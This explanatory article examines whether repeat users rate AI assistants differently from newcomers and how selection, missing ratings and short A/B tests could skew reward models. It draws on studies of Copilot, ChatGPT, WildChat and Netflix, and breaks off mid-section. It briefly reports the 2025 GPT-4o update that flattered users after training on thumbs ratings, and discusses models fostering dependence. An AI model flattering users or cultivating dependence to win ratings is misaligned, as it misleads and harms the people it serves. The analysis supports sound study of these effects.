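# Do repeat users give different feedback from first-time users, and does it bias the training of AI models?

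## User feedback, reward models and three ways repeat users can differ

Companies that run AI assistants collect user feedback, such as a thumbs-up under a reply or a choice between two drafts, and use some of it to train later models. First-time users give feedback during or just after their first session, while repeat users have already used the system in earlier sessions, perhaps hundreds of them. If the two groups judge the same reply differently, a model trained mainly on one group's feedback may suit the other badly. Training may also favor whatever keeps the most frequent users coming back, whether or not it benefits them.

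Repeat users often give different feedback from first-time users, though the size and even the direction of the gap vary by product. Much of the gap can arise without anyone changing their mind, because people who dislike a product tend to leave and only some of those who stay rate it. Feedback from live users can also change how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. It is much harder to establish whether repeat users in particular drive such changes, or whether their data makes models foster dependence.

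### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two replies. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company interprets as a judgment, such as copying an answer or continuing a conversation. OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats their return as a sign that the product is useful, a signal that only repeat users can supply.

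Explicit feedback is easy to interpret but scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta found that users left heart-shaped "Love" reactions on about 0.1% of the messages from the company's chatbot. The researchers call these reactions implicit, but a user has to press and hold a message to leave one, which makes it a deliberate judgment. Companies could ask for ratings more often, but such requests can disrupt the conversation, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

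Implicit feedback is plentiful but often unclear. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% of these messages contained no clear judgment of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues extracted this kind of feedback from WildChat and a second collection, then trained models on it. The models improved on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones.

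### From pairs of replies to a reward model

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first build a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single numerical score. They then train the assistant to write replies that score highly.

The training data usually consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which reply a person preferred. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Both replies can be wrong, so the preferred one isn't necessarily correct.

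To turn these choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen over B. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. During training, developers compute the probability that the current scores assign to the reply the person chose in each recorded pair, then adjust the reward model to raise it. Over many pairs, the predicted probabilities come to match the observed choices as closely as possible. If people pick A over B in 70 of 100 comparisons, A's lead settles near 0.85 points.

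Two features of the formula matter for repeat users. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing, and it has no term for the person choosing. The reward model therefore fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, whether they make them on their first day or after a year of daily use.

Ratings of single replies can also train a reward model. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million replies, each marked as having received a Love reaction or not, to predict the probability of one. They raised the share of positive examples in the data to 10%. Peng and colleagues sorted users' follow-up messages into four grades of satisfaction and trained a model to predict the grade. Their work also shows that a small number of skewed judgments can greatly distort a reward model. Some users had marked the chatbot down for rightly refusing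 a sensitive request, and the team corrected about 572 of these cases in a data set of roughly 186,000. Without the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred the proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with them.

In the second stage, the assistant writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Within that limit, any pattern that raises the score becomes more common, including ones nobody wanted.

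Few laboratories now rely on one score. Meta's team combined three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models, both trained on expert annotators' judgments, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the Love model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI rates each reply on several weighted signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like it. Lambert also lists automatic checks, which work well where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, and preferences generated by other AI models. Much of the human data comes from paid workers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for preference selection and that the later stages of training aim at the values in a written constitution. Ratings from live users are therefore one of several training signals. Outsiders seldom know how much weight those ratings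 carry, and any bias from repeat users can affect the finished model only in proportion to that weight.

### Three sources of a gap

Repeat users may rate an AI assistant higher than first-time users do because people come to like it more as they use it. The same difference could also arise because people who disliked the assistant stopped using it, or because satisfied users make up a larger share of those who leave ratings among repeat users than among first-time users.

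**Who stays.** A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who is in them. Han and colleagues found signs of one when they compared people's first-day reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of Love reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in the share of thumbs-down reactions went with 7% lower odds. These correlations are modest, but as one would expect, the people still active in the second week had on average been a little happier from the start.

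Usage records show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Heavy users, defined as people active on at least 26 days, wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work than occasional users. Most of the difference was already present in their earliest conversations, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals over time. This suggests that people who keep using the tool differ from other users from the start, and that practice explains little of the gap. The study measured behaviour but did not record ratings, so it cannot show how satisfaction changes.

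**Who leaves a rating.** The users who remain also differ in whether they give feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models this as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion and 0 otherwise, and Y is the feedback the company sees. A copied answer (Y = 1) requires both. If an answer isn't copied, the user may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. In the paper's example, satisfied users often paste the answer to a factual question into a document, but hardly anyone copies anything from open-ended chat, so a developer who counts not copying as dislike will conclude that people dislike chat.

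How readily users give feedback depends on the person as well as the task. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. The association was weak, and the sample, which was young and drawn partly from AI forums, does not represent ChatGPT users as a whole. Of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback buttons, about a third did not know the buttons existed, and they might well learn about them with more use. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate a reply, and the whole conversation around that rating may then be used for training. The company therefore learns only from the conversations these people chose to rate. Some users also rate far more often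 than others, which gives them more weight in the pooled data.

With repeated use, the same person may come to rate comparable replies differently. A novelty effect is a response that is unusually strong at first only because something is new, and habituation is the weakening of a response with repetition. Both would lower ratings over time, while growing trust or attachment would raise them. Of the three ways repeat users can differ, only this one is a change within a person, so only this one would justify saying that using the product alters people's judgment of it.

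### When the product changes too

Ratings that the same person gives months apart may be of different versions of an assistant. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that ChatGPT's voice mode could now use different models and that daily limits would depend on the user's plan. Someone who joined in spring and gives a lower rating in autumn may have tired of the assistant or may be rating a different version.

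Users' tasks also change over time. Hicke and Tomlinson split each person's active days into quarters and found that Bing Copilot users pursued roughly 10 to 30% fewer distinct purposes and subjects in the last quarter than in the first, having settled on what the tool was good for. If people drop the uses that disappointed them, their average rating will rise even though they would rate any given reply the same as before. First-time users change too. In the same data, people who joined later in 2024 behaved differently from those who joined earlier, so comparing this month's newcomers with people who joined last winter mixes the effect of tenure (the time since first use) with that of joining date.

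Many assistants also store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, so a repeat user and a first-time user who type the same words can get different replies. OpenAI reported cases in which this memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 first-time users rate an assistant from 0 to 100. The 50 enthusiasts give it 80, and the 50 sceptics give it 40. A month later, 40 of the enthusiasts and 10 of the sceptics still use it, and each rates it 5 points lower than before.

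| Who rates, and when | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, first session | 50 people at 80 | 50 people at 40 | 60 |
| The 50 who will stay, first session | 40 people at 80 | 10 people at 40 | 72 |
| The same 50, a month later | 40 people at 75 | 10 people at 35 | 67 |

The mean rises from 60 to 67 even though every user who stayed likes the assistant less. The middle row separates the two effects. Selection raises the mean by 12 points, from 60 to 72, entirely because the sceptics leave. Within-person change then lowers it by 5, to 67. A company that sees only the overall rise may conclude that people like the assistant more as they get to know it.

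Everyone in the example leaves a rating, but not all real users do. If half of the remaining enthusiasts rate the assistant and only one of the 10 remaining sceptics does, the company receives 20 ratings of 75 and one of 35. The mean rises to about 73, even though no one's opinion has changed any further.

The calculation depends on the middle row, which a company can fill in only if it can match each repeat user's rating with the one that person gave at the start. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company detaches thumbs ratings from the user's ID before using them and does not combine them with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but makes such matching difficult. The loss of 5 points also doesn't cover the 50 people who left, who may have done so because their opinions fell much further.

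How much these differences affect a reward model depends on the form of the feedback. A general cooling lowers ratings of single replies, but it cancels out when users compare two replies, because a person who marks every reply down by 5 points still prefers the same one and the difference r(A) − r(B) doesn't change. The sceptics' departure would also leave these comparisons unchanged if sceptics and enthusiasts liked the same replies best. Pairwise training picks up a repeat-user effect only when tastes differ, for instance if the people who stay like warmth or agreement more than the people who left, or come to like them more through use.

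## Who comes back and who leaves a rating

People who keep using an assistant differ from those who give it up, and much of the difference is present early. Hicke and Tomlinson's analysis of Bing Copilot records is good evidence for this because of how they chose which users to study.

Microsoft's records did not identify anyone's first conversation, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024 and treated people who first appeared from April onwards as new. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. The researchers instead drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus about 250 with 50 or more. Roughly half of the 11,905 people sampled were heavy users by the study's cut-off of 26 active days, a far larger share than among all Copilot users. When comparing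 groups, the researchers first averaged each person's behaviour, so each person counted equally regardless of how many conversations they had.

Heavy users had different kinds of conversations from people active on 10 days or fewer. Programming made up 8.9% of heavy users' conversations and 5.1% of the lighter group's, while travel made up 1.2% of heavy users' conversations and 3.2% of the lighter group's. Individual users changed much less over time. Between the first and last quarter of a person's active days, message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%, and task completion rose by 0 to 2%.

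Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did. Simple factual look-ups, for instance, fell from 62% of tasks to 49% in six months. Most of the change came from newcomers with different habits, but a company that watched only the totals might attribute it to users learning to ask for more.

The within-person figures leave out anyone with fewer than four active days, because their use cannot be split into quarters. That excludes some of the people who matter most for selection, those who tried Copilot once or twice and gave up. Their opinion of it may have fallen sharply in that time. The records also stop at the end of September, so the study counts some late joiners as light users even if they later used Copilot every day.

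### Completed tasks and satisfied users

Heavy users' conversations ended in a completed task more often, by 19 percentage points for summaries and about 5 for text generation. If people judge an assistant by whether it completes their task, heavy users should be more satisfied, but the measure of completion is weak. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and decide whether the assistant had completed the user's main task. To check its labels, they labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves without seeing them.

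They agreed with each other on only 62% of the conversations. Their kappa was 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model's labels matched one person's on 52% of conversations and the other's on 39%. Hard cases were unusually common in this sample, and the researchers estimate that in a typical mix they would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations. Many disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and receiving a greeting. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a request was. Heavy users may make more concrete requests, so the gap in completion doesn't show that they liked the answers more.

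*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report on how people use Claude, found a similar gap. In a sample from one week of February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 when the researchers also accounted for country, type of use and the version of Claude. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so these figures don't record users' opinions either.

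Practice may explain the gap, as Anthropic suggests, but the company also points out that its data exclude people who signed up a year ago and then left. If the people who failed most often gave up, the average success rate among the rest would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Comparing people within the same task doesn't rule this out, since those who fail at a task are likely to stop using Claude for it. Long-standing users also joined when Claude may have attracted more technical people. Hicke and Tomlinson found only small changes in individuals, though they studied a different product two years earlier. Their finding makes differences in who stayed and when they joined a likelier explanation than practice for much of the gap.

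### Why WildChat resembles heavy users

Few researchers outside the AI companies have records like Microsoft's, and many use WildChat instead. Liu and colleagues trained models on feedback from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues used it for WildReward. If WildChat's users are unusual, the judgments these models learn are unusual too.

WildChat offered free access to GPT models through Hugging Face in return for permission to publish the conversations. Hugging Face is used mainly by AI developers, which probably explains much of the skew. Even among WildChat users active on 10 days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations, nearly three times the share among comparable Copilot users. Creative writing made up 21.6% of these WildChat conversations, compared with 3.5% on Copilot, and travel hardly appeared in WildChat.

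Hicke and Tomlinson compared the groups overall using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. For the subjects people talked about, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's light users and 0.19 from its heavy users. For the purposes of the conversations, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat is therefore closer to Copilot's heavy users, though it doesn't match them closely.

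Part of WildChat isn't ordinary conversation. Of the roughly 3.2 million conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson started from, 39% open with a 500-character template shared by at least 100 conversations, which suggests that someone was sending requests in bulk. Most of the top templates appear after September 2024, and the researchers left that period out of their main comparisons. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address. One person can appear as several users, and several people who share a connection can appear as one, so it is hard to tell first-time users from repeat users in this data. A reward model trained on WildChat may therefore reflect the preferences of heavy users even if most addresses appear in it only once.

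### Emotional use and dependence

Heavy users can also differ in how emotionally involved they are with an assistant, which bears more directly on whether their feedback would favor a model that fosters dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and researchers from the MIT Media Lab, compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, the feature for talking with ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users on a given day by number of voice messages joined the power-user group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Because one day of very heavy voice use was enough to qualify, some power users might have been fairly new to ChatGPT.

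Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over the conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. All the cues were more common among power users, and some were more than twice as common. Even so, among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth may differ from cue to cue.

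They also tracked power users who had at least 14 days of use. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed level or fell. Some of the falls may be due to how the study selected people, because someone picked on an exceptionally busy day is likely to behave more typically later. A small minority showed a steady rise, and the researchers could not tell whether the assistant or events in users' lives had caused it.

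A survey of both groups received answers from 4,076 people, 1,743 of them power users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Phang and colleagues warn that people chose whether to answer. The survey also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so it missed anyone who used only the app. If the most attached users were also the least likely to visit the website, the survey would understate the difference between the groups.

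### What the 28-day trial randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full report of an experiment by the same team. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 completed it and received $100. The payment probably retained some people who would otherwise have stopped using the assistant, but the results still come from a minority of those who started.

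The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. A third of the participants used ChatGPT by text, a third spoke with a version that had a neutral, professional voice, and a third spoke with a more expressive and emotionally engaging version. Within each version, participants received a personal topic each day, received an impersonal one each day, or chose their own. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so later differences between them can be attributed to the version or the topic.

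Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, much as people do outside an experiment, so the amount of use was not randomised. All nine groups were told to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and everyone could use it for longer. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individuals ranged from 1 to nearly 28.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, about distress when separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average after the first week was a low 1.45. After adjusting for that early score, they found that longer daily use went with higher dependence at the end (a regression coefficient of 0.10) and less contact with other people. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, dependence rose clearly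 in the tenths with the most use.

More use may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more. Some people may also have been prone to both. For example, participants who had used companion chatbots before the trial ended it with higher dependence, and their dependence score after one week strongly predicted their final one. Researchers could test whether more use causes dependence by assigning some people five minutes a day and others thirty. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have felt without one.

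Even the randomised comparisons are hard to interpret, because the assigned version affected how much time people spent. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with either voice than with text, but only after adjusting for time. That adjustment compares voice and text users who spent equally long, and they may be different sorts of people. Typing for ten minutes a day, for example, is more unusual than talking for ten, because the text group averaged less time.

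The tenth of users who spent the most total time with the assistant included more people from the group with an engaging voice and a free choice of topic than from any other group. So how the company designs the assistant partly determines who becomes a heavy user.

### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Neither study recorded how users rated individual replies. Users who stay also choose which replies to rate. Researchers have studied this kind of choice in detail in recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products.

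Their main concept comes from statistics. Suppose that X stands for every rating people would give if asked about everything, and R for the pattern of which ratings are present and which are absent. The ratings are missing at random if

P(R | X) = P(R | X observed)

Ratings are missing at random if the chance of a given pattern of gaps depends only on the ratings that are present. A developer can then ignore the gaps and still estimate people's tastes without bias. But if people leave songs unrated because they dislike them, whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, and the ratings are missing not at random.

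*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) tested the condition on LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study through a link in the player. Each rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. For the 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs by choice, the researchers compared those earlier ratings with the ratings of the random songs.

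Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs listeners chose to rate. In about 1,700 cases across the whole study, a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the gap came mostly from which songs people chose to rate. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Marlin and colleagues also used the random ratings to estimate how likely a listener was to rate a song, given their opinion of it. For each rating level, they divided the share of all possible ratings that were in the database at that level by the share of random songs that listeners placed at that level.

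| Listener's opinion of the song | Estimated chance of a rating | Ratings expected from 1,000 such songs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% | 14 |
| 2 stars | 1.1% | 11 |
| 3 stars | 2.7% | 27 |
| 4 stars | 6.3% | 63 |
| 5 stars | 22.5% | 225 |

If someone's opinions were spread evenly over the five levels, their true average would be 3 stars, but with these chances, the average in the database would be about 4.4.

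In the survey, 78% of listeners said they very often rated songs they hated, yet the estimated chance of a one-star song being rated is tiny. This is likely because LaunchCast used people's ratings to decide what to play, so listeners seldom heard songs they hated. Repeat users of a chatbot can similarly stop asking for things it does badly. Their ratings would then cover fewer of its failures than the ratings of newcomers, who are still trying things out.

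Ignoring the missing ratings led to poor predictions. When a standard model was trained on the ratings people had volunteered, its predictions of their ratings for random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. When the researchers added estimates of how likely people were to leave a rating, the error fell to 0.71. Much of this gain depended on random ratings from another 400 listeners, and the model did considerably worse when it had to learn those likelihoods itself, even with the estimates as a guide.

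Developers usually check a model on data held back from training, but that test would not have exposed the problem, because the held-back ratings have the same skew. As Marlin and colleagues made the standard model more complex, it fitted the volunteered ratings better but predicted ratings of the random songs slightly less accurately. A reward model that accurately predicts held-back thumbs ratings may likewise be wrong about the many replies that users chose not to rate.

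The LaunchCast study explains which songs people rate. It doesn't explain which people give ratings, because everyone in the main analysis had already rated at least ten songs. Cooper and Zafiroglu found a weak link between daily chatbot use and rating replies with the thumbs buttons, but they relied on people's own reports. Server records would be better evidence. A company could count how many replies each person saw and how many they rated, then compare people by how long ago they joined and how many days they had used the chatbot.

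### Who writes reviews

The average rating in online reviews can change without any individual changing their mind, because the people giving ratings change. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) models a product that each person buys at most once and reviews truthfully. Nobody reviews it twice, so any trend in the average must come from changes in who buys it.

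In their model, x is how much a person likes the features visible before purchase, such as a book's author. The quality the person finds after buying is q. People buy if x plus the value of the quality they expect exceeds the price, so the earliest buyers have high values of x. The average early review then differs from the opinion of the whole population by

bias = ρ × (σq / σx) × (average x among buyers − average x among everyone)

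ρ is the correlation between x and q, and the two σ terms measure how widely q and x vary between people. If an author's fans also enjoy the new book more than other readers would, ρ is positive. Early reviews are then too favorable, and the average falls as more typical readers arrive. If the keenest early buyers are unusually sensitive to faults, as Li and Hitt suggest for some commercial software, ρ is negative and the average rises. If ρ is zero, the average stays flat. Li and Hitt tested the model on Amazon book reviews and say it may explain why the ratings of most products decline.

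The same reasoning applies to comparisons between long-time and newer users, because an assistant's long-time users are also its early adopters. Their tastes may raise its ratings if they were enthusiasts, or lower them if they were demanding experts.

Frequent reviewers tend to be more demanding. Moe and Schweidel (2012), in *Online Product Opinions*, examined how the ratings already on display affect whether people post a rating and what rating they give. Positive ratings encouraged people to post, and negative ones discouraged them. Occasional posters tended to go along with the ratings they saw, while active posters tried to stand out. *What Influences Customers’ Online Comments*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the data behind this work as ratings of 200 products by 2,436 customers of an online retailer. It reports that more involved customers lowered their ratings to distinguish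 themselves, while less involved customers raised theirs to join a positive consensus.

In a simulation based on these data, described in the marketing magazine GfK MIR (2013), the more critical and active posters also made up a growing share as ratings accumulated, so the average rating fell and opinions became more varied. Disagreement prompted them to post, while more satisfied, occasional customers stayed silent. The average fell faster where customers held strong opinions on both sides than where they were moderate, even if their average opinion was the same.

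These results don't carry over directly to chatbots. Someone who posts many reviews isn't necessarily a heavy user of any one product, and a person who presses thumbs-down under a reply can't see how others rated it, so those ratings can't influence theirs. But the same customers were also more likely to rate products they felt strongly about, in either direction, and that tendency doesn't depend on seeing other people's ratings. The review results are also a reason not to assume that the most active raters are the most satisfied. An assistant's average rating would rise if unhappy users left, but fall if its frequent raters were especially critical.

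### Why short tests contain too many heavy users

Even if every user rated an assistant, how long a company collected ratings would affect whose opinions it received. Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users a new version, keep others on the old one and compare the two groups after a few days or weeks. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta et al., 2019) showed that these tests include too many heavy users.

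Their example is a website with 200 users. Half are heavy users who come every day, and half are light users who have a 50% chance of coming on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light users, so about two-thirds of its participants are heavy users. A longer test gives more of the light users time to appear.

| Length of test | Heavy users included | Light users included | Share of heavy users |
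|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 days | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| 3 days | 100 | 88 | 53% |
| 7 days | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The excess nearly disappears within a week here, because even the light users come every other day on average. Many users of real products come once a month or less, so the excess lasts much longer. A user whose daily chance of coming is p appears at least once in k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If users' daily chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of all users who appear at least once is k/(k + 1). A one-day test therefore includes half of all users, and a 14-day test still misses one in fifteen.

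Wang and colleagues calculated what this does to a common measure, the average effect of a change per user per day. People who never appear during the test contribute nothing to the total effect, but they should count in the number of users by which the company divides. Since the company doesn't see them, it divides by too few people. With daily chances spread evenly, the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by 1 + 1/k. It is twice the true value after one day and about 7% too high after 14. More generally, the bias is approximately

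bias ≈ true effect × f(0) / k

where f(0) reflects how common extremely light users are. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the bias, and long tests are expensive and prone to problems of their own.

A correction called the jackknife uses this regular shrinkage. The company computes the estimate from all k days, then k more times, leaving out a different day each time, and averages those k results. The corrected estimate is k times the full estimate minus (k − 1) times that average. Suppose the true effect is 1 and daily chances are spread evenly. A two-day test gives 1.5 on average, and each single day gives 2. The corrected value is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1, the true effect.

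In simulated 14-day tests with a true effect of 0.333, the jackknife correction changed the average bias from 0.022 to −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues also added a novelty effect, so that the change being tested had more impact on people who had used the product on fewer days. With that addition, the correction reduced the bias from 0.037 to 0.013, leaving about a third of it.

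The correction assumes that the new version does not change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues say this holds for most of the experiments they have seen, and it may well hold for a new button or a faster page. It fails for a model that fosters dependence, which changes how often people return. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants spent more time with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, so even a change in an assistant's manner may change how much people use it.

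The average rating can then fall or rise even if nobody's opinion of the website changes. Suppose that each version of the website has 100 heavy users, who visit every day and rate it 80, and 100 light users, who rate it 60. The new version is more habit-forming and brings light users back on 75% of days instead of 50%. On a typical day, the old version receives ratings from 100 heavy and 50 light users, for an average of 73.3. The new version receives ratings from 100 heavy and 75 light users, so its average is lower, at 71.4. If the new version instead drew back only the people who already liked it most, its average would rise.

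Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether the two groups are active on the same number of days before applying the correction. A difference would mean that the correction no longer holds, but it would not show whether people were returning because the assistant helped them or because they had come to depend on it. If dependence takes weeks to develop, a short test might also end before any difference appeared.

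## How one person's ratings drift in recommender systems and online products

To find out whether individuals change how they rate, researchers need many dated ratings from each person. Film and review sites have collected these for years, and Netflix released an unusually large set for a public competition. It contains more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about half a million customers, made between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used these ratings to separate slow changes in a person's standards from swings that last a single day.

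### Slow drift and single-day swings

Koren starts from a simple prediction that ignores time:

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far user u tends to rate above or below that average, and b_i is how far above or below it people tend to rate film i. In his example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

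He then lets the user's term depend on the date t:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u × dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The first part, b_u, is the person's usual level and stays fixed. The middle part is slow drift. To calculate dev_u(t), Koren counts the days between the rating and the average date of all that person's ratings, raises the number to the power 0.4, and adds a minus sign if the rating came before the average date. The power makes drift slow down further from the average date, so 100 days gives about 6.3 and 1,000 days gives about 15.8. The model multiplies this number by α_u, which it estimates separately for each person. Someone with an α_u of −0.02 would rate about 0.13 stars lower 100 days after their average date and 0.32 stars lower after 1,000 days.

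The last part, b_u,t, is a separate adjustment for each day on which the person rated anything. On average, people gave ratings on 40 different days. Koren added this part because a person's ratings on a given day tended to cluster around a single value. Possible explanations include the person's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, and another member of the household using the account.

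Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical prediction error in stars that gives large errors extra weight. He tested each version on ratings made later than those he used to fit it.

| What the prediction allows for | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes over time | 0.9799 |
| Films gain and lose popularity | 0.9771 |
| Users also drift slowly | 0.9731 |
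| Users also vary from day to day | 0.9605 |

Roughly two-thirds of the total improvement of about 2% comes from the daily adjustments and only a fifth from slow drift, although these shares might have been different if Koren had added the parts in another order. A daily adjustment can't predict someone's mood on a day with no other ratings, but it stops one unusual day from distorting the estimate of their usual level. A difference between a single early rating and a single late one is therefore likely to reflect those two days more than slow drift.

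Users' tastes can change as well as their generosity, so Koren applied the same three-part formula to each user's preferences for different kinds of film. His most detailed model, which let films' popularity and users' generosity and tastes change, had an error of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 when all three were fixed. He doesn't report how much of that improvement came from tastes alone. Tastes seem to change slowly. In the model in *Streaming Recommender Systems* (2016), the correlation between users' earlier and later tastes took 3.12 years to halve, compared with 13.06 years for the traits of the items they rated.

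Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, but the more he reduced their weight, the worse the predictions became. This was because old ratings still held information about what people liked and which films appealed to the same viewers. A developer who simply discards old feedback may therefore make predictions worse.

These results show that individuals' ratings drift, but not whether they tend to rise or fall. α_u can be positive for some people and negative for others, and Koren doesn't report an average. He also measures time from the middle of each person's history, so the model doesn't treat the first few sessions, when a novelty effect would be strongest, differently from later ones.

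### The jump in 2004

In early 2004, the average Netflix rating rose abruptly from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Someone who followed a group of customers from 2003 to 2005 might have concluded that people give higher ratings the longer they use the service.

Koren considered three other explanations. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films, the stars might have come to mean something different, or newer customers might have been less demanding than early adopters. He rejected the last explanation because people who had been rating since before 2003 showed the same shift.

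To examine the other two, he split the model's predictions into one part for how well a film matched a person's tastes and a baseline for everything else. The match rose steadily from early 2004, so people were increasingly rating films that suited them. But the baseline also jumped once at about the same time, which better matching can't explain. Koren suggests that Netflix may have changed the labels on the stars, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it" for five stars, though he leaves the cause open. Lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute the jump to a change in Netflix's interface.

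A change in the product usually reaches everyone on the same date, while the effects of experience should appear at similar points in each person's use of the product. Researchers can tell the two apart if they have records of people who joined at different times.

Koren found a similarly misleading pattern in film ratings, which were higher for older films than for new ones. The match between viewer and film rose steadily with the film's age, but the baseline did not rise at all among films at least 1,500 days old. People apparently watch new films that don't quite suit their taste but choose old ones more carefully. The Bing Copilot users who narrowed their range of tasks over time may also have been choosing more carefully.

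### Reviewers who gain experience

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, tested whether each person's ratings change at their own pace. They collected about 15 million ratings from the beer sites BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, the wine site CellarTracker, and the food and film sections of Amazon. Each collection spans at least ten years.

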